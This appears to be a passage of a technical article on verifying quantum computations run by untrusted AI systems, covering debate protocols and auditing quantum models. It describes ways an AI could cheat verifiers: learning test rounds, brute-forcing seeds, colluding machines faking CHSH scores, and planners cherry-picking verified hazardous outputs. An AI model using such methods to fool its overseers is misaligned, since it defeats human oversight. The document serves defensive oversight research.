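An AI can cheat even a mathematically sound protocol if it learns the verifier's random choices early enough. In the earlier history-state example, an AI that knows which test is coming can send a state that passes it every time. Without that knowledge, even its best forgery sometimes fails, so repeated testing exposes it.

The same kind of leak breaks other protocols. A prover that can identify Broadbent's test rounds can run those correctly and return false results in the rest. In Mahadev's protocol, a prover that learns the coin flip before it commits can prepare for the coming round. Leaked trapdoors are worse, because the prover can then invent results as if it had solved LWE. Even an attack that only distinguished keys with claws from keys without them would be dangerous, because it would reveal which measurements the verifier wanted.

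A capable AI might get this information by breaking into the verifier's computer, or by having written the verifier's software. It could also guess the seed, the number from which the verifier's computer generates its random choices and keys. The AI would generate the keys from each possible seed until they matched the ones it received. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so at a million a second the AI could try them all in about 72 minutes. A 128-bit seed from a good physical source of randomness rules out this search.

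If the verifier reuses a key, its decisions can leak the secret behind that key. A prover might change one bit of its answer and see whether the verifier still accepts. Over many claims, this could reveal where the two halves of a claw differ, and eventually the secret itself. The verifier can prevent this by drawing new keys for every claim, or by withholding its decisions until it has retired the old keys.

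The safest arrangement is to run the verifier's software on a separate computer that has its own source of randomness and no connection the AI can use other than the protocol's messages. In the entangled-pair version of Broadbent's protocol, the verifier can also wait to choose the type of round until the AI has finished its work, so the AI cannot discover the choice early.

### Two machines 30 kilometres apart

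Protocols with two entangled machines don't need LWE, and the machines may share random numbers, entangled qubits and a complete strategy before the run. They can even run two copies of the same AI model. Each copy can then predict how the other would answer any question, but not which question the other has just received. The limits of 75 and 85 per cent in the CHSH game already assume the best possible strategy.

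A single bit of communication between the machines during the run is enough to destroy the guarantee. Suppose the first machine can send its question to the second. If the first always answers 0, and the second answers 1 when both questions are 1 and 0 otherwise, they win every game without any entanglement. By losing 15 per cent of games on purpose, they look like an honest quantum pair, and the verifier would then rely on qubits that don't exist.

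Distance can rule this out. Suppose the verifier has two stations 30 kilometres apart, one beside each machine, and both release their questions at the same moment. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so it covers the distance in

30 ÷ 300,000 = 0.0001 seconds, or 100 microseconds.

If an answer reaches its station within 100 microseconds, it can't depend on the question at the other site. If the stations' clocks might disagree by a microsecond, the limit should be 99 microseconds. A signal through optical fibre would take about 150 microseconds, but the verifier should base the limit on 100 because the AI might have a radio or a laser, which would be faster.

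The verifier only has to know where its own stations are. If the operator secretly put all its hardware halfway between them, the questions would take 50 microseconds to reach it and the answers another 50 to return, so no answer based on both questions could arrive before the limit.

In a hundred microseconds, a superconducting machine with 50-nanosecond gates can run about 2,000 successive gates. Trapped-ion gates are much slower, so a trapped-ion machine might manage only a few. Longer computations need more distance. A one-second job would require 300,000 kilometres, most of the way to the Moon, and opposite sides of the Earth allow only about 42 milliseconds.

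The machines can communicate between runs, because the error bound applies to each run whatever information they already have. If a run takes too long for distance to prevent communication, the verifier has to isolate the machines by cutting network links, shielding them from radio signals and giving them separate power supplies. Isolation gives a weaker guarantee, because it depends on the inspectors thinking of every channel the AI might use.

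The verifier's own network could become such a channel. If the verifier sends questions to its stations over an encrypted line, an AI that can break the encryption could read one machine's question and pass it to the other. The weaknesses announced in December could therefore matter even for a protocol that uses no cryptography itself. In the CHSH game, each station can avoid the problem by drawing its question locally. Other games need the machines' questions to be related, so the verifier can deliver them in advance in sealed storage.

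### Faults in the trusted device

If the verifier relies on a small quantum device instead, random preparation errors are fairly harmless as long as they are unrelated to the verifier's secret choices. For example, if the device sometimes sends minus instead of plus, honest provers fail more tests and the verifier may reject good results. Errors that depend on the secret choices are dangerous, because the prover can learn something from them about the key or the type of round.

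A flaw that seems negligible in a two-qubit laboratory demonstration could ruin the verification of a large circuit, because small leaks of information add up across qubits. Suppose such a flaw lets the AI guess from each qubit whether the round is a test, and each guess is right 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the guesses are independent, the majority guess is right about 74 per cent of the time with 1,000 qubits and about 98 per cent with 10,000. The AI can then limit its cheating to rounds that it is confident are not tests.

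Devices that send more than one photon are a common source of leaks. A weak laser pulse with an average of 0.1 photons contains at least two about 0.5 per cent of the time, or in about one in twenty of the pulses that aren't empty. The quantum one-time pad hides only a single copy of a qubit, so if the prover gets two copies with the same key, it can measure one directly and the other after a Hadamard gate, and compare the results. Devices that emit photons from a single atom or ion largely avoid sending extra photons.

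Leaks can also come from outside the quantum state, like the 6.6-nanosecond timing difference Drmota and colleagues found in their detectors. Or the prover could shine a bright pulse back along the optical fibre and infer the device's settings from the reflection, though components that let light through in only one direction reduce this risk. None of these leaks would show up in the test results, so the overseer must have the device inspected separately. The overseer also shouldn't let the AI it is checking design the device or update its software.

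| Assumption | How it could fail | How the failure would show | Would it show at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LWE is hard | The AI solves it at the key length in use | Someone publishes or reports an attack | Not in the protocol's results |
| A hash acts like a random function, in one-message protocols | The AI finds a shortcut for choosing its own coin flips | Someone publishes an attack on the hash | Not in the protocol's results |
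| The verifier's choices and trapdoors are secret | The AI breaks in, guesses a seed or learns from reused keys | An audit of the verifier's computer finds the leak | Only if someone looks |
| Two machines can't communicate, because of distance | Answers arrive too late, or the clocks are wrong | Recorded times exceed the limit | Yes, if the clocks are right |
| Two machines can't communicate, because of isolation | The AI finds a hidden channel | Inspectors find the channel, or the CHSH score is too high | Probably not, if the AI is careful |
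| The trusted device prepares the right states | Random errors change some qubits | Honest provers fail more tests | Usually |
| The trusted device leaks nothing | Extra photons, timing or reflections reveal its settings | Laboratory tests of the device find the leak | Not in the protocol's results |

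## Computations that consult human judgement or another black box

Most of the protocols described so far require the verifier to have the full list of gates. An AI system's work often includes steps that nobody can write as gates, such as asking a person whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model this work as a program that can query an oracle. The oracle stands for human judgement and other outside sources, such as search results and sensor readings.

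For example, a researcher might ask an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system must find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. It consults the oracle to determine whether a particular study has a clear flaw.

Overseers are in much the same position with real people. They can ask questions and see the answers, but they have no formula that produces them. A result *relativises* if it stays true when all parties can query the same black box, whatever the box contains. UK AISI's alignment team uses the rule, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is a heuristic. It doesn't apply to tasks that people can specify exactly, such as factoring, and a proof that relativises may still need more computing power than any AI system has.

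### Why the sum-check fails with a black box

The sum-check protocol turns logic into arithmetic. If x and y are bits, "x and y" has the same value as x × y. The product is also defined for other numbers, so a verifier working modulo 7 can substitute 5 and 3 and get 15, which equals 1 modulo 7. In the last step, the verifier compares this value with the prover's claim.

The formula could instead be "x and O(y)", where O(y) is a person's answer to question y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The verifier would then need the value of 5 × O(3), but the only questions are 0 and 1. It could ask both and draw a straight line through the answers. If the person says yes to question 0 and no to question 1, the line is 1 − y. O(3) is then −2, which is 5 modulo 7, so the formula's value is 5 × 5 = 25, which is 4 modulo 7.

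This works because there are only two questions. With 20-bit questions, there would be about a million questions. In a large number system, the extended function's value at a random point would almost always depend on every answer. The prover could supply that value, but the verifier couldn't confirm it without asking all the questions.

Other single-prover proofs have the same problem. Suppose a prover claims that a person would approve all of a million possible clauses, but the person would reject exactly one. A verifier that asks about 1,000 random clauses has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. As Aaronson and colleagues recount, Fortnow and Sipser showed in 1988 that for some oracles no interactive proof can handle all claims of this general type. But a second AI system given the task of refuting the claim could name the bad clause, and the verifier could then disprove the claim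 with one question.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, the two take turns making statements, and a human judge then decides which one wins. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In the theoretical version of debate, the judge has polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate can then settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Any such problem can be written as "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂", and so on, ending in a simple formula. The debater defending the claim chooses the x values, the challenger chooses the y values, and the judge evaluates the formula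 once.

Suppose the claim is that there is a bit x such that, for every bit y, a person says yes to question xy. If the person says yes to 00, 10 and 11 but no to 01, the claim is true, and the defender wins by choosing x = 1. If the person also says no to 11, the claim is false, and the challenger wins by choosing y = 1. In both cases, the judge asks the person only the question xy that the two players chose.

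The judge's question always consists of 0s and 1s, so the person can answer it, and the argument works with any oracle. If each debater made 50 choices, there would be 2^100 possible questions, but the judge would still ask only one. However, an honest debater might have to search exponentially many continuations to find a winning choice.

### Checking one disputed step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly efficient debate*, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work than either debater. In the simplest protocol:

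1. Debater A writes out a transcript of the whole computation, including each question to the oracle and its answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, by redoing one operation or asking the person one question.

If A's final answer is wrong, the transcript contains at least one wrong step, and an honest B can find it by doing the computation itself. If the transcript is correct, any step B names will pass the check.

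The judge doesn't read the whole transcript, so A might try to change it after hearing the objection. To prevent this, the judge questions separate copies of A that can't see each other's answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. If A is a language model, removing the earlier messages before asking is enough. In another of their protocols, which doesn't need the copies, A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, B says which half of the computation contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half. Twenty rounds narrow a million steps down to one, but the judge has to handle the full contents of the memory.

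People may answer the same question differently, so in one version A states how likely each answer is. For example, A might say that three-quarters of people would find a certain caffeine study flawed. If B objects, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares the result with A's figure.

The number of human answers needed grows with K², not with the length of the computation. K measures how sensitive the result is to the oracle. If every probability in the oracle shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. Even when K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question under the published protocol's settings, because it has to estimate the probability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

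*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) improves on these protocols with one for problems that have stable decompositions into subproblems. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and no protocol that uses only black-box queries to human judgement can do better on these problems.

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that the two AI systems in a debate may not be equally capable, may lack the right incentives, and may both be untruthful. A dishonest debater may also need only polynomial time to write an argument whose flaw would take exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a transcript that people could check in full given enough time.

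### Why a quantum computation has no short transcript

A quantum computation can't meet that requirement. Measuring each step would ruin the computation, and a classical judge can't read a history state. A classical transcript would have to list the amplitudes after every gate, and a 50-qubit state has 2^50 of them.

The judge could handle a list that long, because each amplitude depends on only a few earlier ones. For example, the circuit with two Hadamard gates turns 0 into plus and then back into 0. Suppose A claims that the final amplitude for 1 is 1, when it is really 0. To get the new amplitude for 1, a Hadamard gate subtracts the old amplitude for 1 from the old amplitude for 0 and divides by √2. A therefore has to claim earlier amplitudes that would produce this 1, such as 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. B objects to the second. The judge calculates it from the starting amplitudes, 1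 and 0, and gets +1/√2, so A loses.

With one- and two-qubit gates, each claim depends on at most four earlier ones. In a circuit with a million gates, the judge would follow a single chain of a million claims. The debaters can also turn a claim about a yes-or-no answer into a claim about one amplitude by adding steps that copy the answer to a spare qubit and then run the original circuit backwards. The amplitude for returning to the starting state with "yes" on the spare qubit is the probability of a yes.

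The debaters have to know individual amplitudes very precisely, but running a quantum computer doesn't reveal them. If a 50-qubit state is spread evenly over all 50-bit strings, each amplitude has size 2^(−25), or about 0.00000003, and any particular string appears about once in 10^15 runs.

Debaters with unlimited computing power could calculate the amplitudes, so in principle debate can settle any claim in BQP. This remains true if the circuit queries an oracle, because an oracle gate changes only the sign of an amplitude, and the judge can check the sign by asking the oracle one ordinary question. But two debaters with ordinary quantum computers couldn't debate this way.

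### Forrelation and the limits of one prover

Two theorems from autumn 2026 show that no single-prover proof with unconditional soundness can check quantum computations for every possible oracle. Both use a problem called Forrelation, which asks how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. Let f and g be functions that turn an n-bit string into a single bit. Their *forrelation* is

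2^(−3n/2) × Σ (−1)^f(x) × (−1)^(x·y) × (−1)^g(y),

where the sum covers all pairs of strings x and y, and x·y is the number of positions where both strings have a 1.

Suppose n is 1 and both functions are always 0. The first and last factors are then always 1, and x·y is 0 unless both x and y are 1:

| x | y | x·y | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
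| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The terms add up to 2, and dividing by 2^1.5 (about 2.83) gives a forrelation of about 0.71. Every pair of one-bit functions gives either 0.71 or −0.71, so values near zero require longer strings.

The problem is to decide whether the forrelation is at least 0.6 or lies between −0.01 and 0.01, given that one of these is true. A quantum computer starts with n qubits set to 0 and applies a Hadamard gate to each. It queries f, applies the Hadamard gates again, queries g, and applies them once more. The final amplitude for all zeros equals the forrelation. In the one-bit example, the queries change nothing and the three Hadamard gates turn 0 into the plus state, in which 0 has amplitude 0.71.

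The machine therefore returns to all zeros at least 36 per cent of the time in the first case and at most 0.01 per cent of the time in the second, so a few runs can distinguish the two cases. The number of queries a classical computer needs grows exponentially with n.

Bouland and colleagues proved that the help of a prover doesn't solve the classical computer's problem. They constructed an oracle for which a version of Forrelation has no interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time classical verifier, however powerful the prover is. The proof compares strongly forrelated pairs of functions with completely random pairs:

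1. They write the verifier's chance of accepting as a tree. At each point where the verifier sends a random message, they average over the possible messages. Where the prover replies, they take the reply with the highest chance of success.
2. They replace each choice of the best reply with a smooth approximation, so that the result changes only gradually when the functions change.
3. They turn forrelated pairs into random ones by small steps, and show that the average chance of acceptance changes by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n.

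The verifier therefore accepts random pairs almost exactly as often as forrelated ones. The bound holds even if the number of rounds grows as fast as e^(n/10).

Bouland and colleagues also found an oracle under which a quantum computer can solve some problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, but can't always prove those answers to a classical verifier. Even when a certificate exists, the quantum computer may have no efficient way to find it.

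Oral and Podder (2026), in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, extended the main result in November to quantum algorithms that never make a mistake. In their version, the forrelation is exactly +1/2 or −1/2. A simple quantum test with one query gives a certain outcome with probability p = (1 + forrelation)/2, which is 3/4 or 1/4. Two more queries change this probability to p × (3 − 4p)²:

- If p is 3/4, the new probability is 3/4 × 0² = 0.
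- If p is 1/4, the new probability is 1/4 × 2² = 1.

Three queries give the right answer every time, but a prover still can't convince a classical verifier that the answer is right. So the barrier doesn't come from the small error probability that BQP allows. Oral and Podder's problem also lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, but so does Mantri's variant of recursive Fourier sampling, whose answer a single efficient quantum prover can prove. Being outside the hierarchy therefore doesn't determine whether a problem's answer can be checked.

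The theorems don't affect protocols that use the circuit's written-out gates, such as Mahadev's, which also assumes that LWE is hard. But these protocols don't automatically extend to circuits that query a black box, because a history-state test checks a gate by measuring the few qubits it acts on, whereas an oracle gate acts on every qubit of the query at once. Aaronson and colleagues list as an open problem whether a cryptographic protocol with one efficient prover can work with any oracle.

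### Two provers and an exponentially long record

Aaronson and colleagues gave a proof system for quantum computations that works with any oracle, which a system with only one prover can't do. A classical verifier questions two provers that can't communicate and share no entanglement. The questions are about an imaginary record of the computation, which describes the quantum state after every gate.

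The record stores each state as a tree of probabilities, along with the sign of each amplitude. For example, two qubits might have amplitudes 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2 for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tree then gives a probability of 1/2 that the first bit is 1 and, for each value of the first bit, a probability of 1/2 that the second bit is 1. To find the amplitude for 10, the verifier multiplies the two probabilities along that branch, takes the square root and applies the stored sign, which gives −1/2. The verifier can also draw a string by choosing each bit in turn with the probability in the tree, which gives the same distribution as measuring the state.

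To check a gate, the verifier draws a string from the state after the gate and looks up its amplitude. It then uses at most four amplitudes from the previous state to calculate what that amplitude should be. If the gate is an oracle query, the verifier needs only one earlier amplitude and one ordinary question to the oracle. Repeating this check a polynomial number of times catches any significant error in the record almost every time.

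For 50 qubits, the record has about 2^50 entries for every step, so nobody writes it down. The verifier sends the first prover the random numbers for a complete check, and the prover reports every entry the verifier would have read. The verifier then asks the second prover for one of those entries and rejects if the answers differ. The second prover isn't told which check the entry belongs to, so it has to answer as if it were reading from a fixed record.

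Bouland and colleagues explain why their theorem doesn't rule this out. A single prover sees the whole conversation and can choose its best reply at each point, but each of two separated provers has to give the same reply whenever it sees the same messages, even if the rest of the conversation is different. This makes lying harder, and the argument about best replies no longer works.

The honest provers, though, seem to need abilities that no real machine has. A prover asked for the probability of the fiftieth bit, given the first 49, might have to examine a branch that turns up once in 2^49 runs. Bouland and colleagues note that the provers seem to need at least the power of a quantum computer that could keep only the runs with a chosen outcome, however rare, without taking any longer.

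### One prover for computations that tolerate wrong answers

A single prover can also give only limited help in checking classical computations that consult an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that when the oracle gives random answers, the verifier of some t-step computations must make a number of queries roughly proportional to t, so it saves little over doing the computation itself. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

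A computation might count the yes answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and report whether the total is odd. A single wrong answer would change the result, and a check of a small random sample would probably miss it.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi get around this by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most economical protocol for such computations works as follows:

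1. The prover does the computation and sends a hash that commits it to all its questions and the oracle's answers.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random entries, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the verifier will probably find one. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. With ε at 1 per cent, checking 200 questions leaves a 13 per cent chance of missing every false answer, and checking 1,400 reduces that chance to below one in a million. These numbers are the same whether the computation asked ten thousand questions or ten million.

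Chen, Kalai and Xi give three other protocols. The table leaves out constant multipliers, and σ sets the soundness error at 2^(−σ).

| Restriction | Holds against a prover with unlimited computing power? | Growth in oracle queries | Value for ε = 1%, σ = 20 and d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Yes | σ/ε | 2,000 |
| Robust, with d levels of questions that depend on earlier answers | Yes | σ × d/ε, times powers of logarithms | 6,000, before the logarithms |
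| Robust, with or without such levels | No | 1/ε for a fixed error | 100 |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | No | 1 | 1 |

The last protocol needs only one query because it can handle oracle inputs other than 0 and 1, such as O(3). If the oracle is a polynomial that can be evaluated at these inputs, checking one random point exposes a false set of answers almost every time. Someone can compute such an extension for a database, but a person can't answer question 3 when the only questions are 0 and 1.

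Robustness is the more plausible restriction for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that people make mistakes, so an output that changes with a few answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The single-prover protocols fit tasks whose result depends on a broad pattern of answers, such as an average rating. They help less when a few answers can decide the result. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one bad clause makes it unacceptable, and nine people judge each clause. Changing five answers on one clause can change the verdict, so the computation tolerates at most four wrong answers in 9,000, or about 0.04 per cent. With this value of ε, the verifier's 2/ε queries come to about 4,500, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about every clause. A single decisive clause is a realistic worry, since Brown-Cohen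 and colleagues cite misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Debate fits the contract better, because an opponent can point to the bad clause.

### When the black box is a person

The quantum theorems assume that the computer can query the oracle in superposition. A single quantum query changes the sign of the amplitude for every question whose answer is 1 at once. Forrelation is easy for a quantum computer only because of such queries. With ordinary queries, a quantum computer would need exponentially many, as a classical computer does, because it could learn no more about the two functions from them than a classical computer could.

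A person can read only one definite question, not a superposition of questions, so the computer must measure its qubits before asking. A computation that consults people therefore consists of separate quantum runs with ordinary questions and answers between them. This suggests that the theorems of Bouland and colleagues and of Oral and Podder don't prevent an overseer from checking it. This is an inference from how the oracles work, and none of the papers proves it.

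If the inference is right, an overseer could check such a computation in parts. Each quantum run has a known list of gates, a classical input and a classical output, so the overseer can check it with a protocol such as Mahadev's. The overseer can check a human answer by asking again. If there are 1,000 runs and each check has a soundness error of one in a billion, the chance of accepting any false run is at most one in a million.

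The oracle theorems could still matter if the black box is a machine. A quantum computer could query a database in superposition if the data were in quantum-readable memory. It could also run a reward model, a program trained to imitate human judgements, on many questions in superposition. If the overseer has the program, the reward model is part of the circuit and protocols for known circuits apply, but the overseer must still find out whether the program judges as people would. If the program is secret, it is a black box that accepts superpositions, and no general single-prover proof is available without further assumptions. Some real programs may still be checkable, because the theorems show only that such proofs are impossible for some oracles.

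Splitting the computation would also let two debaters narrow their dispute to one step. Debater A could publish a log of every run's input and output and every human answer, and debater B could name one false entry. The judge would check only that entry, so a job with 1,000 quantum runs would need one run of a computationally demanding verification protocol instead of 1,000. Both debaters would need only ordinary quantum computers.

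This would work best if each run gave the same answer almost every time, because B could then find a false entry by repeating the runs. If a run produces a random sample, B can't show that the logged sample is false, since a machine working correctly might have produced it. The judge would have to verify the sample when the machine generates it.

Nobody seems to have published a debate protocol with efficient quantum debaters and a classical judge, and two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found none. The closest existing work changes one of these conditions. *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games* (Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani, 2012) has a classical verifier and two efficient quantum provers, but the provers don't oppose each other. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* has opposing provers, but its verifier is a quantum computer.

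*Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) reports that games between competing provers can settle every problem solvable in exponential time, and that allowing quantum messages doesn't let them settle any more. These provers have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't show what two real quantum computers could prove in such a game.

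## What a passed check leaves unknown about an AI system

A verification protocol can establish that a quantum computer ran the specified circuit, but not whether that circuit does what its overseers want. A computer that correctly runs a harmful circuit can still pass every check.

Suppose a chemical company uses an AI planner to choose a solvent for a new process. The planner runs on ordinary chips and calls a quantum computer to screen compounds. The screening circuit classifies each compound as "suitable" or "unsuitable" using 400 adjustable angles, which the company trained on its engineers' past decisions. The planner submits compound 17, and the quantum computer returns "suitable". An auditor checks the result with 20 runs of Mahadev's protocol and accepts it.

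The auditor now has good evidence for one exact statement: this circuit, with these 400 angles and this description of compound 17, answers "suitable" at least two-thirds of the time. If the circuit really gave that answer at most a third of the time, and LWE is hard, the auditor had only about a one-in-a-million chance of accepting. But the certificate doesn't answer any of these questions:

| Question | What could be wrong despite the certificate |
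|---|---|
| Why did the planner submit compound 17? | It may have left out safer compounds |
| What does "suitable" mean? | The engineers may have favoured cheap solvents, so the circuit learned to recognise low cost |
| Do the angles contain a hidden exception? | Someone may have trained the circuit to approve anything with a certain supplier code |
| What will the planner do with the answer? | It may order a tonne when the engineers wanted a sample to test |

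If compound 17 triggers the hidden exception, the circuit's correct output is "suitable", so the protocol confirms it even though "unsuitable" would be better advice. A machine that returned "unsuitable" because of a fault would fail the check.

A planner can also mislead an auditor by choosing which verified outputs to show. Suppose another circuit proposes compounds at random, and 1 per cent of its proposals are hazardous. If the planner runs the circuit 300 times, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one hazardous proposal. It could then show the auditor only a hazardous proposal, with a valid certificate.

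If this planner has a bad goal, the goal is probably in its classical part, which overseers can save, rerun and examine. Sevilla and Moreno did not settle whether advanced systems will be classical agents that call quantum subroutines or agents that run entirely on quantum hardware. The more of a decision the quantum circuit computes, the more overseers need to know about what happens inside it.

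### Reading a state partway through

Measuring a quantum computer partway through a run ruins the computation, except in special cases such as the non-destructive tests of Kalai and colleagues. An auditor who knows the gates and the input can instead rerun the circuit, stop it after, say, the third layer, measure the qubits, discard them and start again. These measurements examine fresh copies of the state that the same gates should have produced in the run that gave the answer, but they don't examine that run itself.

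The method has three main limits. If the input was a quantum state from an experiment, it may be impossible to prepare it again. If the circuit makes measurements with random outcomes partway through, different runs reach different states. With ten random bits, only about one run in 1,024 follows the same path as the original run. And an untrusted operator can recognise the shortened circuit and run only that one honestly.

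The work an audit takes depends on how much the auditor wants to know. A full description of the state of n qubits, including any noise, takes 4^n − 1 numbers. That is 3 for one qubit, about 17 million for 12 qubits and about 10^30 for 50. Estimating one chosen quantity takes much less work. If each run gives +1 or −1, the average of N runs has a typical error of at most 1/√N, however many qubits there are. So 10,000 runs estimate the quantity to within about 0.01, and a million to within about 0.001. The overlap between the machine's state and a reference state is one such quantity, provided the auditor can prepare the reference.

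Sevilla and Moreno also sketch a tripwire inside the computation. An extra qubit, the flag, starts as 0 and flips to 1 in any part of the superposition that meets a forbidden condition. If no part meets it, measuring the flag gives 0 and doesn't disturb the computation. If the forbidden parts have a total probability of 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1. Someone has to write the condition as quantum gates, so a flag could catch a compound on a banned list but not a goal that nobody can define.

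In *Watching Quantum Models Think*, Gasparini and Iacopetta (2026) built a small quantum version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and stopped its circuits early on an IBM quantum processor. The model had 12 qubits in four groups of three, one group for each input token. In one task, the first token determined which of the other three the model had to copy. They stopped the circuit after the input stage and after the first of its two layers, and also ran it to the end, with 4,096 runs for each of 96 circuits. They then calculated the mutual information between groups, which is how much knowing one group's result reduces uncertainty about another's. It reached 1 per cent of its final value after the input stage and 83 per cent after the first layer.

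These numbers are less clear as evidence about the model's reasoning. In a simulation of a second version of the model, the first layer produced only about 5 per cent of the final mutual information. Gasparini and Iacopetta describe the two versions' patterns as having the same shape, but most of the mutual information arises in different layers. In a control task, each position only had to repeat its own token, so the groups did not need to exchange information. The simulated model still developed more mutual information than it did when copying one token to every position. Gasparini and Iacopetta attribute this to a restriction on how they read out the answers.

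Hardware measurements can miss correlations. Two qubits with amplitudes 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are as entangled as two qubits can be. Measuring both in the 0/1 basis gives all four results equally often, so the results have zero mutual information.

Gasparini and Iacopetta produced the most convincing evidence by disabling the gates that connect the groups, which reduced the model's accuracy on the copying task from 100 per cent to 15 per cent. This shows that the model needs those gates, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

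### Classical shadows

An auditor may not know in advance which quantities will matter. Karaiskos, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Complexity and Extension of Classical Shadows*, study a method for this situation. In its most common form, the auditor repeatedly takes a fresh copy of the state, measures each qubit in one of three ways chosen at random, and records the choices and results. These records make up a *classical shadow*, from which an ordinary computer can later estimate many quantities.

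For a quantity that involves two particular qubits, one record in nine has the right pair of measurements. A 50-qubit state has 11,025 such two-qubit quantities. Estimating all of them to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 94,000 copies of the state, whereas measuring them separately would take about 115 million. The auditor can store the shadow and decide later which quantities to estimate. But for a quantity that involves 20 qubits, only one record in 3.5 billion has the right measurements. Other kinds of shadow can estimate some quantities that involve every qubit.

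If the operator makes the measurements, the auditor also has to consider whether the shadow is genuine. *How hard is it to verify a classical shadow?* (Karaiskos, Rudolph and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem of deciding whether any quantum state could have produced a given shadow. For example, a shadow might imply that qubit A is perfectly entangled with qubit B, and B with qubit C. No state satisfies both claims, though either could be true alone. In a large shadow, a contradiction can be spread over many qubits. The paper proves that the problem is QMA-complete for the common kind of shadow, so even a quantum computer probably can't solve it efficiently in every case.

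The paper by Karaiskos, Raza and colleagues appeared in September 2026 and covers more kinds of shadow:

| What the shadow describes | Difficulty of checking that some state fits it |
|---|---|
| Quantities that stay the same when qubits change places | Efficient on a quantum computer, or on a classical one if the quantities come in a convenient form |
| Quantities measured only directly or after a Hadamard gate | At least as hard as any problem in QMA |
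| Particles such as electrons, or modes of light | At least as hard as any problem in QMA |
| Every combination of the three measurements on all the qubits | At least as hard as any problem in QMA, and as any problem whose "no" answers have classical certificates |

They also considered an operator that has correct data about every pair of qubits and wants to invent data about groups of three. Under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient classical algorithm can always do this, even if only one quantum state fits the pair data.

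These results concern the hardest cases, so an auditor may still find contradictions in many false shadows. But a shadow without contradictions doesn't prove that the operator prepared the right state. The operator could set all 50 qubits to 0, measure them and send a valid shadow of the wrong state.

Karaiskos and colleagues note that a client who can question the machine could use Mahadev's framework instead. The sampling protocol of Kalai and colleagues seems to fit particularly well, because a shortened circuit followed by random measurements is itself a sampling circuit. The protocol could therefore in principle verify each record. The 50-qubit example would need about 94,000 verified samples.

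### Explaining a quantum model's answers

Researchers often explain a model's answer by estimating how much each input contributed to it. This can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons, such as a solvent circuit that relies on the supplier code. The simplest methods replace an input with a neutral value and see how the answer changes. They need only the model's outputs, so they work on quantum models too. A thorough version tries every combination of inputs, but six inputs have 64 combinations and 50 have about 10^15, so in practice researchers test a random selection.

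Other methods use the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. In many quantum models, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. A gradient of about 2^(−25) takes roughly 2^50 runs to measure.

*Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2024) proposes two explanation methods designed for quantum models. One of them, Taylor-∞, uses the fact that if a circuit loads each input only once, as an angle, its output is a sum of products of sines and cosines of the inputs. For example, suppose the output is cos x and the neutral value of x is 90 degrees, where the output is 0. At x = 0 the output is 1. The usual straight-line method attributes 1.57 to x, whereas Taylor-∞ attributes exactly 1. With several inputs, Taylor-∞ ignores the effects of inputs acting together.

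The other method, quantum layerwise relevance propagation, assigns each entry of the intermediate quantum state a share of responsibility for the output, then traces those shares back to the inputs. This requires a classical computer to store the whole state, which takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. An auditor with enough memory can usually rerun the circuit classically as well, so the method is least useful for machines that classical computers cannot simulate, even though these are the ones auditors most need explained.

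Gil-Fuster and colleagues tested both methods on a six-qubit model that sorted artificial data into four classes. Each example had six inputs, three of which mattered for each class. The explanations showed that the model used only two of those three. No method was consistently best, and the new ones had no obvious advantage over existing ones. In a harder version of the task, the shares from Taylor-∞ missed the model's output by 52 per cent on average, compared with 40 per cent for the straight-line method.

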